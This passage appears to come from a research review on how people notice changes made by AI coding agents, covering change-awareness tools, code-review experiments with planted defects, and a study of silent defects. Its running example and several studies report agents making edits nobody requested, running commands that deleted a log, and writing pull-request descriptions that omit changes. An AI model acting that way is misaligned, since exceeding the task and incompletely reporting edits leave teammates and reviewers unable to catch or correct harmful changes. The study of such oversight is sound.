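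Participants nevertheless used the plain replay about 32 times per scenario, roughly six times per interruption, and did not use it less over the experiment. Although they had no better tool to switch to, their continued use shows that heavy use is poor evidence that a tool works.

St. John and colleagues conclude that the plain replay was worse than no support. They base this on speed, since the catch rates were the same. The significant difference from the map alone came from an analysis that separated ring crossings from harder changes. They also tested only one replay speed. A slower replay that people could pause might do better, though it would take more time.

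People who had only markers missed few changes but made the most errors of any group. They could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. A teammate whose editor flags the settings file as modified, without showing the edit, is in much the same position. Ring crossings were the easiest changes to guess, because an aircraft just inside a ring had probably recently crossed it. A teammate who sees a retention period of 30 days has no similar way to guess that it used to be 90.

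Participants using CHEX had a perfect catch rate, but the log in the simulation listed every significant change, so they could score 100% by working through the table. An agent's own summary of its code edits or web actions may leave changes out. A diff is complete, but it includes trivial changes, so the reader has to pick out the important ones. In the simulation, fixed rules selected the important changes. A team could write a similar rule to flag any change to a retention period, but only if someone thought of it in advance.

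The benefit may also depend on how much else people have to do. When later researchers tested CHEX in an air-warfare simulation where spotting changes was only one part of defending the ship, the tool made operators more vulnerable to change blindness.

### What a returning collaborator needs to know

People who share a document or a codebase may need to know more about each change than the naval operators, who needed only a few facts. Tam and Greenberg (2006) argue in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* that returning collaborators first want to know whether anything has changed since they last looked, and that finding out should take almost no effort. They cite an evaluation of TeamWave, a program with shared virtual rooms, whose users had to log in, go to a room and look for changes themselves. People visited too rarely, missed changes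 when they did visit, and became reluctant to leave urgent information there.

If something has changed, Tam and Greenberg list six further questions. The table applies them to the running example.

| Question | Answer for the teammate | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | In the settings file, outside the date function | Diff |
| Who? | The agent, working for the delegator | Version history |
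| What? | It edited the retention period for customer records | Diff |
| How? | 90 became 30 | Diff for the result, trace for the steps |
| When? | Yesterday, after the teammate last opened the project | Version history |
| Why? | Unknown, unless someone recorded a reason | Summary or trace |

People may approach these questions by file, by person or by part of the project. A delegator would probably start with the agent's work, and a teammate with the files they are about to use, so a single list in a fixed order may suit only one of them. CHEX users could re-sort their list.

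Tam and Greenberg distinguish two kinds of answer to the "how" question: the *outcome history*, the difference between the old and new states, and the *process history*, the steps in between. A newspaper editor needs only the outcome of a reporter's revisions, while an artist who wants to learn a technique needs the process. The naval replay showed people the process, although their task was to report outcomes.

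The reason for a change is the hardest of the six to supply. Tam and Greenberg thought software could not work it out, because reasons depend on expertise, priorities and working habits that a computer cannot sense. They expected authors to write most reasons themselves. A language-model agent can attach a reason to every edit, but a teammate could then accept a shorter retention period that nobody wanted because the agent's reason for it seemed plausible.

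The framework is a checklist for designers and does not measure what people notice. Tam, who co-wrote it, came closer in an earlier pilot study, reported in *Change Awareness in 2D Graphical Workspaces* (2002). Tam asked nine people to imagine they were software designers returning to a team project and to explore mock-ups of an editor for class diagrams, which show the parts of a program and how they relate. Every mock-up colored the changed parts and added one of four displays: an animated replay, a storyboard with a panel for each change, short labels such as "Add" and "Del," or a written description.

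Tam asked participants what had changed, how, when and by whom, and then had them rate each display from 1 ("useless") to 5 ("very effective"). Written descriptions scored just over 4, labels about 3.6 and storyboards 3. Five of the nine participants liked the descriptions best, and only one preferred the animation. Participants recognized most actions in the animation at once but had to replay it repeatedly because the changes did not stay on the screen.

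Participants' ratings did not always match their accuracy. Many preferred labels and descriptions because they were quick to read, but people answered more accurately with animations and storyboards, which sometimes took longer. The study had only nine participants and did not test a version without change information, so it can't establish how much any display helped.

### A visible agent and a rating of awareness

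If people stay in the file while an agent works, a designer can try to show the agent's edits as they happen. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Codellaborator*, a programming assistant that offers help and edits code without being asked. It might step in when a programmer finishes a block of code, runs the program or stops typing for 30 seconds. The agent has its own cursor in the editor, with a bubble that shows what it is doing, and its new code stays highlighted for five seconds.

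Eighteen computer science students used three versions in varying order, each for a different Python task of up to 30 minutes. In the PromptOnly version, the agent responded only to requests. The CodeGhost version added unrequested help but gave the agent no visible presence. The full Codellaborator version kept that help and added the cursor, the status bubble and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

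After each task, students rated their awareness of the agent's actions on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.56 for PromptOnly, 5.44 for the full version and 4.17 for CodeGhost. Pu and colleagues report that the three versions differed significantly (χ² = 12.7 with 2 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). That χ² value corresponds to a p of about 0.002, which is still significant.

Ratings did not differ significantly between the full version and CodeGhost, the comparison that matters most for the visible cursor. The only reliable difference was between PromptOnly and CodeGhost. In interviews, eight students said the agent's presence made them more aware of what it was doing, while four found it distracting. The ratings could not have isolated the cursor's effect anyway, because the full version also added the attached conversations.

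This rating, like the self-rating scales for situation awareness, cannot show what people missed. PromptOnly may have scored highest because the agent did nothing unless a student asked, so there was less to miss.

The study's records also leave open whether students noticed what the agent did. The agent took the initiative 398 times, and in 138 of these cases the student did not engage with it. Pu and colleagues write that these students "ignored or did not notice" the agent. A student who ignores a suggestion has seen it and decided against it, whereas one who does not notice an edit may later build on code they have never read. Stopping the task shortly after an edit and asking which lines the agent had changed would have shown whether the student had noticed.

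A moving cursor also helps only people who are watching. Codellaborator did not keep its record of agent-written code between sessions, so a teammate who opened the file the next morning would have seen neither the cursor nor the highlighting.

### Testing a delegator and testing a teammate

A delegator can compare the result with what they expected. The developer in the running example asked for a date fix, so any edit to the retention period should look out of place. The teammate never saw the request and has only a memory of the project and a general idea of how it should behave. Even after seeing that the retention period changed from 90 to 30, the teammate cannot tell whether the developer wanted the change.

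People who know what to expect may still miss a departure from it. Tam and Greenberg describe a case from Canmore, Canada, where the planning office asked developers to revise their plan for a housing subdivision. The developers also added a gate across the main entrance. The office approved the plan without noticing the gate, and the oversight came to light only after the gate was built. The developers said they had told a staff member, while the office said its key people had not seen a small change in a complex plan. This is a single, disputed anecdote, but people checking for the changes they requested could plausibly overlook an extra one.

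The naval participants resembled teammates more than delegators because they had not given the aircraft any orders, but they had watched the map before each interruption and knew which kinds of change to look for. Tam's participants also played returning teammates, but they had never worked on the project and knew their job was to find changes. Pu and colleagues' students were closer to delegators. They knew the goal of each task and had tests to check the result, though they had not requested some of the edits and none of them returned from an absence. None of these studies tested teammates who return to do other work and have no reason to suspect a change.

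Experimenters could compare the two roles fairly only if both groups spent the same time with the original project. Otherwise, they could mistake a difference in memory for an effect of the role. One group would then give the agent its task and leave. The other would leave without seeing the request and return to do an unrelated job in the same files. Both groups' files would contain the same planted changes.

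Some failures are noticeable only to the delegator. If the agent skips part of the request, the omission changes nothing in the project, so a teammate should not lose points for missing it. Delegators and teammates may also need different records of what changed. A delegator can learn from "Fixed the date function as requested" that the job is done, but a teammate whose report depends on 60-day-old customer records needs to know that those records will be gone by tonight.

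## Code review: how the order, size and description of a diff affect what is caught

A teammate often has a chance to see an agent's change before it becomes part of the project. In *code review*, someone other than the author reads a diff, comments on it, and approves it or asks for corrections. A diff is a complete record, like the naval operators' change log, but reviewers still miss things. Software researchers have measured how often reviewers miss defects by planting some in code written by people.

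### How an experiment with planted defects works

Participants review a diff containing a few planted defects, in a tool much like the one they use at work, and comment on whatever they think needs fixing. They may not know the defects are there. Afterwards, an experimenter compares every comment with a list of the defects.

The catch rate depends on how strictly the experimenter matches comments to defects. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) counted a defect as found only if a comment was close to it and clearly described it. A reviewer who wrote "Is this right?" beside the faulty line would not have been credited with finding the defect. Under this rule, a reviewer who missed a defect could have scrolled past the line or read it carefully and thought it was fine.

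Reviewers who have a time limit may miss a defect because they never reached it. If there is no limit, they stop when they are satisfied, as they would at work, and the time they take can be measured as another result. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, distinguish *effectiveness*, the share of defects that a reviewer finds, from *efficiency*, the number found per hour.

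False alarms are harder to score in a diff than they were for readers A and B, who judged 40 separate passages. A code reviewer can object to any line or combination of lines, so the number of possible false alarms is not fixed. Experimenters therefore usually cannot calculate d′, but they can still count mistaken comments. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues sorted comments that did not match a planted defect into false alarms and suggested improvements. Neither category fits a comment about a real defect that nobody planted.

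### A file's place in the list

GitHub and Gerrit, two popular review tools, list changed files alphabetically. If the agent's fix is in dates.py and the retention period is in settings.py, the teammate sees the fix first. Many reviewers follow the tool's order. In slides for a talk, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file on the list.

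Fregnan and colleagues tested whether this order affects what reviewers catch. They wrote a Java change of five short files and put a defect in each of two unconnected files. The first file should have given customers at membership levels 2 to 4 a 10% discount, according to its documentation, but the code left out level 2. The second calculated shipping costs, and a missing "break" statement doubled the cost of parcels to the UK.

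The final sample was 106 people, 72 of them software developers. They reviewed the change online as they normally would, without knowing about the defects. For 56 participants, the discount file came first and the shipping file last. For the other 50, the experimenters renamed the files to swap their positions.

| Defect | Caught when its file came first | Caught when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
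| Discount leaves out level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" doubles shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount defect is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011). Fregnan and colleagues describe it as 64% lower odds, which is easy to misread as a 64% lower catch rate. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who did not, and they fell from 34/22 to 18/32. The catch rate fell by 25 percentage points.

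For the shipping defect, the difference was smaller and not significant (p = 0.346). This doesn't show that position matters for only one kind of defect. The shipping counts are compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the effect for the discount defect, and a rough test of whether the two effects differ gives a p of about 0.25. A difference in skill between the groups is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because each group did better than the other on the defect it saw first.

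Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the discount defect takes more effort to find than the missing "break". An experienced reviewer can spot a missing "break" as a familiar pattern without fully understanding the code, but has to compare the code with its documentation to find the discount defect. If they are right, a teammate would be especially likely to miss the shorter retention period at the end of a long diff, because "30" looks fine to anyone who isn't thinking about the promise to keep records for 90 days.

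Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, though the software could not detect whether they were reading. After the experimenters revealed the defects, 73% of participants said the file's position had not affected their chances of finding the discount defect. Each participant saw only one order, so none of them could know whether position had made a difference.

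Repository records are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Fregnan and colleagues also analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined whether a file's position was related to later bug fixes in 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed 30th.

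That gap is modest, and the order of the files may not have caused it. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th file, and Rahman and colleagues found higher rates of later bug fixes in very large pull requests anyway. Alphabetical order may also put different kinds of files in different positions. A later bug fix may also touch a file that had no bug when the reviewer read it.

### Splitting a change and shortening it

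An agent that fixes a date function and shortens a retention period in one diff has combined two unrelated changes. Developers call this a *tangled* change and are often advised to split it. Di Biase and colleagues tested this advice with 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. Participants first became familiar with the code of a small arcade game by adding three features to it. They then reviewed two changes to the game, one that gave an enemy new behavior and one that reorganized a method shared by all the enemies.

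Together, the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. Half the participants received the changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. The experimenters asked participants to check that the code worked correctly, set no time limit and recorded their screens.

The 14 people with the single pull request found 20 of a possible 42 defects, and the 14 with the split version found 17 (p = 0.6). Review times were also similar, at about 14 and 13 minutes. Splitting didn't affect how well participants understood the purpose of the changes, measured by how far they agreed with statements about it. Di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks when the changes were untangled, and took about the same time.

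The null result for defects is imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the data are compatible with splitting having raised the catch rate by about 12 percentage points or lowered it by about 26. One of the three defects contributed almost nothing to the comparison because only one of the 28 participants found it.

Splitting the diff seemed to reduce false alarms, from six to one (p = 0.03). In one of the six, a reviewer objected that the code never used a variable, although the program needed it to count repetitions. The published figures imply that six people in one group and one in the other raised one false alarm each. But Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p of about 0.08. The result is worth repeating with more reviewers before a team relies on it.

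Baum and colleagues found a clearer benefit from having less code to review. Their 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers, spent a median of 84 minutes reviewing one small and two large changes to an open-source program. The experimenters had added defects to all three changes, and reviewers found a significantly larger share of them in the small one. The small and large changes were different pieces of code, so the defects in the small change may also have been easier to find.

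These results do not contradict those of di Biase and colleagues, whose participants had to read the same 100 lines whether or not the diff was split. A team may therefore gain less from asking an agent to submit its edits in separate pull requests than from getting it to change less code.

Baum and colleagues also measured *working memory* capacity, which is how much information a person can hold while using it, in 45 of the participants. The tests alternated between remembering items and doing another mental task. People with more capacity tended to find more *delocalized* defects, which are hard or impossible to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The association was moderate, and there was almost none for other kinds of defect. The shorter retention period could be a delocalized problem for the teammate, who has to connect a number in the settings file with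 the code that deletes records and a report that needs older ones.

The experiment also tested the theory that a tool should order a change so that related parts are together, which leaves reviewers with less to hold in mind. If parts *a* and *b* are related and *c* is not, the theory predicts that *a, b, c* and *c, a, b* are both better than *a, c, b*. Unlike Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, the theory concerns which parts are next to each other, and it does not predict which of the two good orders is better.

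The results were in the predicted direction but not significant, and Baum and colleagues had recruited fewer people than they had calculated they needed. They conclude that they cannot say reliably whether order matters. There is therefore little reason to fear that a tool would do harm by grouping related files, but this evidence does not justify expecting a large benefit.

### Do agents' descriptions match their edits?

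A pull request has a title and usually a description, which may influence what reviewers look for. None of the three experiments varied the description, and di Biase and colleagues gave both groups only a short title. Fregnan and colleagues describe a related experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which reviewers could see a comment pointing out one bug. The comment did not make them overlook other kinds of bug, and it reminded them of a kind they did not usually check for. This is mildly reassuring about text that draws attention to a problem, but a description that leaves out a change would not remind reviewers to check it.

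Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with edits in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They joined each title to its description, reduced the diff to its added and deleted lines, and calculated how similar the two texts were. One measure counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Two others use language models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In all three cases, the score is the cosine of the angle between the description's list of numbers, *d*, and the code's list, *c*:

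similarity = (d · c) ÷ (|d| × |c|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the length of the lists. A score of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions. For word counts, a score of 0 means the texts share no words.

| Measure | Median for agents | Median for people |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.094 | 0.068 |
| Meaning, by CodeBERT | 0.938 | 0.935 |
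| Meaning, by GraphCodeBERT | 0.830 | 0.807 |

Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on the first three measures and on a fourth that has no fixed scale. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions match their edits at least as well as people's do. But similarity to the edits is a poor guide to whether a description is complete.

Suppose the agent's diff contains the word "date" 20 times, "parse" 10 times and "retention" twice, once in the deleted line and once in the added one. The description mentions "date" twice and "parse" once, but not "retention." If we ignore other words and the extra weight for rare ones, the similarity score is 0.996. Adding one mention of "retention" makes the description cover both changes but gives it a worse score, 0.946, because the word then makes up a larger share of the description than of the diff.

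Scores based on meaning have a similar weakness. Each summarizes a whole text, so one changed line among hundreds may barely affect the score. Ogenrwot and Businge also give no scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, so it is hard to know how much agreement a score of 0.94 represents, especially when most pull requests in both groups score above 0.9. Their sample also leaves out unmerged pull requests, some of which may have had worse descriptions.

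To count omissions, someone has to list the changes in a diff and check whether the description mentions each one. Gong and colleagues came closer to doing this, but they classified only descriptions already identified as inconsistent, so their figure of 22% for omissions applies to those descriptions and not to all descriptions written by agents.

A simpler check compares the label on a pull request with the files it changes. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests that an existing dataset labels as documentation work. Of those by agents, 29.0% did not change any documentation file, compared with 16.6% of those by people. Some of these mismatches are probably artifacts of the method. The researchers identified documentation by file names and folders, so they would have missed explanatory comments in code files, and they acknowledge that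 the dataset's labels do not always match their own classification. Even so, a reviewer who skips a diff because it seems to be documentation could miss a change to the program.

### How often developers check an agent's diff

In *Sharp Tools* (also released as *Why AI Agents Still Need You*), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent built into the code editor Cursor. The developers chose 33 open issues from projects they had worked on and gave the agent 269 prompts. They thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens, which gives better evidence of reading than a log of opened files.

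The developers followed the agent's work live during 95% of the responses that included code changes. They then checked the diff after 67% of those responses and the agent's written explanation after 31%. The three developers who had used Cursor before checked diffs about as often (66%) but explanations less often than the others (18% against 35%). Their preference for the code could protect them from a misleading explanation. A teammate who reviews the change later has not watched the agent work and may depend more on its explanation.

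The other third of the code changes did not necessarily go unread. Some developers may have seen enough while the agent was working, and the study's coding scheme includes a category for accepting a suggestion with the intention of checking it later. The study had no planted changes, so it did not measure whether developers who checked a diff found everything in it. The developers also knew that a researcher was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

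The 38% rate of unrequested code changes, also from this study, is based on roughly 135 prompts, because the other half of the 269 asked for code changes. Kumar and colleagues report that some of the extra changes were welcome, and one developer said the agent had anticipated what they wanted. Another had to reject the agent's edits and tell it to make only the change requested.

The agent also ran terminal commands after 10% of the prompts that had not asked for any. In one case, it started new tests, which deleted the test log a developer was reading. Such side effects may never appear in a diff. Teams usually keep log files out of version control, so a reviewer could check every line of the agent's diff and still miss the deletion.

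Five developers complained that the agent's explanations were too long. One of them missed a link in a response and searched the web for the same page. This lapse occurred naturally, and the researchers could identify it only because they saw what the developer did next.

These results are from early 2025, when the developers were using an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most were new to the tool. Rates of checking may have changed since, as agents improved and developers got used to them. The study also covers only developers who had delegated the work themselves and so knew what they had asked for. Participants in all three review experiments read code written by people. In a later experiment, 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that introduced defects.

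### What a merge without comment can show

Repositories contain far more reviews than any experiment, so they could be used to estimate how closely people check agents' work. Yamasaki and colleagues report that people merge agents' documentation with little follow-up. They found 119 files in which a person's commit (a saved set of changes) came after an agent's. In 41 of these (34.5%), the person deleted nothing. In 102, the person deleted no more lines than the agent had added, and an average of 86.8% of the agent's added lines in those 102 files appeared to survive.

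These numbers are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the documentation. The researchers subtracted the number of lines the person deleted from the number the agent had added, without checking whether the deleted lines were ones the agent had added. They did not count text that people added, or discussions during review. The person may also have opened the file for an unrelated reason. Good documentation that someone read closely and bad documentation that nobody read would both leave a record with no deletions.

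Review comments are no better as a measure of what people notice. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined 6,819 merged pull requests by agents and found review comments on only 1,501, or 22%. Developers merged about three-quarters of the pull requests without adding any commits of their own. For 6,337, or 93%, the same person gave the agent its task and merged the result. That person may have read every line and told the agent what to fix in a private chat, and has little reason to leave themselves a public comment.

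The 93% figure suggests that, for most of these changes, no second person was involved in the final decision. This matters to a team where everyone assumes that merged changes have had a reviewer. But the figure is evidence only about who approved the changes, and a teammate may still have read the diff without leaving a record.

Rahman and colleagues point out that a file may have no comments because it was correct, because someone inspected it silently, or because the reviewer overlooked it or was too tired to read it properly. A reviewer can also notice a change and mention it in a meeting, decide it is too minor to raise, or fix it later. In their data, files with more comments were no less likely to be involved in subsequent bug fixes, perhaps because reviewers comment more on difficult code.

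The underlying problem is that a comment on a change depends on two probabilities:

P(comment) = P(notice) × P(comment, given that someone noticed)

Repository records can show the share of unrequested edits that reviewers commented on, which is the share they noticed multiplied by the share of noticed edits they commented on, but not either factor separately. Suppose two teams each merge 100 pull requests, each containing an unrequested edit. The first team notices 90 of the edits and comments on a tenth of those, because most are harmless. The second notices only 10 but comments on nine of them. Both teams have nine pull requests with a comment about the edit, although the first noticed nine times as many edits.

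A researcher could distinguish these two teams with a recall probe just after reviewers approve a change, because it would question every reviewer, including those who made no public comments. A larger sample of pull requests would not distinguish the teams.

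## Silent defects from a coding agent: an experiment with 36 programmers

Experimenters who plant problems and record what people do next can separate noticing a problem from commenting on it, which is not possible with repository records. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab did this with a coding agent. They were most interested in *silent defects*, errors that no failed test or other visible signal reveals. The shorter retention period in the running example is also a silent defect, because all the tests pass.

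### Six tasks and three kinds of result

The participants were 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each of the six tasks required one short function. Participants read a brief that listed every requirement and asked the agent for the code, which it wrote directly into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent or reopen the brief. Before they could hand in the function, it had to pass a set of ready-made checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

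Every participant worked under all three conditions (a *within-subject* design). In one condition, the agent's first version was correct. In another, it contained a silent defect but passed the checks. In the third, it contained an obvious defect, the checks failed, and a comment explained the problem. Participants did two rounds of three tasks, with one task per condition in each round. The order of the conditions varied from person to person but stayed the same in both rounds. Between the rounds, the experimenters showed participants how their first three solutions had done. One participant did not work on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 silent-defect tasks for analysis.

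In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. For a member with an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, it returned $40 instead of zero. To find this silent defect, the participant had to test a refund or read the code that handled refunds. Rerunning the example from the brief might not expose it. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but would not expose it either, because the program handled cancellations correctly.

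Participants delegated to the agent with a fuller specification than most delegators write. They had no earlier working version of the function to compare with the agent's, so the experiment measured whether they judged code to be wrong and fixed it, rather than change detection in the strict sense.

### Most silent defects survived

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as resolved if the participant had found and fixed it by the end of the task. The rate varied greatly between tasks.

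| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Left members out of other classes they had attended | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first status reading in the file instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
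| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

With six different defects, the overall figure could have been very different from 39%. The researchers had tried out the tasks on six other people beforehand but had not discovered how much the tasks differed in difficulty.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The improvement remained significant after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks (p = 0.009). One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly in the second round. The first-round figure is therefore probably closer to what people catch when they have no reason to be suspicious. Practice may also have contributed, but the experiment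 cannot separate its effect from that of suspicion because every participant saw their results between rounds.

Programmers who rated themselves more proficient resolved more of their silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57% (p = 0.041 for the trend). Seven people are too few to establish how experts perform. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

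Several features of the experiment make it hard to apply the 39% to ordinary work. The experimenters chose what kind of error the agent's first version would contain, so the figure doesn't measure how often people miss the errors that current agents make on their own. The functions were also much smaller than most software projects. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked serious work more closely. However, people also miss problems in longer and more realistic work. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), over 100 developers worked for about five hours with an agent that made a harmful change, and 94% did not detect it.

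The experiment also used only one interface, which showed the finished code in an editor alongside the agent's messages. The results therefore can't help a team choose between two diff designs, or between a diff and a summary.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues also built a timeline of what participants did in each of the 71 tasks, using messages to the agent, test inputs, code edits, program runs and visits to the brief. When an action was unclear, they watched the video from the participant's smart glasses. They then classified how far each participant had got toward resolving the defect.

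| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the ready-made checks alone | 6 |
| Did more checking, but only of a generic kind | 23 |
| Examined a specific requirement that the defect did not affect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved it after examining a relevant requirement | 26 |
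| Resolved it in another way | 2 |

The largest group of failures came from generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, someone could do both without ever trying a refund. If the researchers had counted any checking beyond the required minimum, they would have recorded checking in 65 of 71 tasks, or 92%.

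In five more tasks, participants thought about what might go wrong but picked the wrong risk, like someone who tests a cancelled charge when the defect is elsewhere. In all, 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks ended before the participant had produced any evidence that could expose the defect. They had the faulty code in the editor the whole time, but it looked plausible and nothing they ran gave a wrong answer. One participant avoided this by asking what the supplied example had left out. The example did not test whether the function ignored capitalization, so the participant tested that and the function failed.

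In another five tasks, participants produced the right evidence and misread it. In the billing task, this would be like entering a charge and an equal refund, seeing $40 and accepting it. A log would show that the person ran a good test and had the result on the screen, but to notice the defect they still needed to work out what the answer should have been.

People were about as likely to do extra checking in the second round as in the first, but they differed in what they checked and how they interpreted the results. The share of tasks in which participants examined a relevant requirement rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which they produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, although neither increase was significant after accounting for the task. The share in which they recognized the defect rose significantly, from 31% to 54% (p = 0.005). Of the participants who produced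 evidence of the defect, 11 of 15 recognized it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people who expect an error are less likely to explain away an odd result.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could show what a passing check establishes and which requirements it leaves untested. That would directly address the most common failure, but they have not tried it.

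### Noticed but not resolved

Participants recognized the defect in at least 30 tasks, or 42%, including the four in which they did not resolve it. Counting only resolved defects would miss people who see what is wrong but cannot repair it, or whose repair does not work. The two defects that participants resolved in another way could raise the total to 32. The paper's text attributes both resolutions to reading and editing the code, while a figure caption attributes one of them to generic checking.

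The gap between recognizing and resolving defects was small, probably because participants had an editor and an agent at hand and were responsible for the result. It could be wider for a teammate who has to ask a colleague about the retention period before changing it back.

Even 30 may be too low, because the researchers inferred recognition from what people did. A participant who saw that the program skipped refunds but assumed this was intended might have done nothing to show it. The classification also took judgment. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the data, the two agreed on 75% of it. Their kappa was 0.63, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

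The opposite error can also occur if the agent repairs a defect that the participant never noticed. One participant reported mostly copying the instructions into the chat and asking the agent to handle edge cases. Asking participants after each task what had been wrong with the agent's first version would have identified those who noticed a defect but didn't resolve it, as well as those who resolved one without noticing it.

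The researchers also included 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct, but they do not report how often participants objected to that code or changed it needlessly. Without that false-alarm rate, readers cannot calculate d′ or tell whether the participants who resolved more defects were better at telling defective code from correct code or were just more suspicious.

### Confidence and detection

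After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. The number of tasks that ended without any evidence of the defect was also 34, but these need not be the same tasks. Average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Seeing their first-round results did not make participants significantly less confident.

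The confidence ratings were also a poor indicator of which tasks were difficult. Participants were more confident about the Conflicts task, where one person in 12 resolved the defect, than about the Tags task, where half did.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found much the same in a test that did include correct items. They showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an *assertion* written by a language model, and asked whether the assertion described the function correctly. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but identified only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was close to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

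The formulas applied earlier to readers A and B can also separate sensitivity from bias here. Participants identified incorrect assertions at a rate of 0.490 (the hit rate) and rejected correct ones at a rate of 0.261 (the false-alarm rate). For the group as a whole, d′ is about 0.6, lower than for either reader, so the programmers had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. The value of c is about 0.33, which means they leaned toward answering "correct." Inattention to a side issue cannot explain this, because judging the assertions was the whole task.

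Some incorrect assertions looked right to almost everyone. One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion required repeats if the first list contained an element twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it identified it as wrong.

Kaufman and colleagues also added plain-English comments to most of the assertions, some accurate and some not. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with a complete comment (p = 0.037) and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). An incomplete explanation may therefore do some harm by making people feel they have understood.

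The two studies had different results for experience, which did not predict accuracy in Kaufman and colleagues' larger sample. The results may differ because writing a useful test takes skills that judging a single line does not, or because the trend among the 36 programmers was partly due to chance.

A second rating in *Looks Fine to Me*, of how thoroughly participants had checked the agent's suggestions, was more informative. It averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. The sixteen people who resolved only one of their two silent defects rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded (p = 0.014). But people gave the rating after the task, so finding a defect may have led them to believe they had checked thoroughly. The ratings were also useful only for comparing the same person's tasks. People who generally rated themselves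 as more thorough did not spend more time on their tasks or run the code more often than others.

### The task after a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist, and that this "snapped me out of it." The researchers therefore expected people to look more closely at the agent's work just after the ready-made checks failed.

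Overall, participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate before and after the visible failure in a round (39% and 40%). The researchers then split the later defects by timing. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 that came directly after the failure and 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. The difference had a p-value of 0.046 in a test that accounts for repeated tasks by the same person.

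This comparison is fragile. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more successes would have tripled the rate to 27%. Only two of the six programming tasks, Equipment and Waitlist, appeared in both groups. The difference was still significant after adjusting for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but the measure of difficulty came from about 12 people per task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

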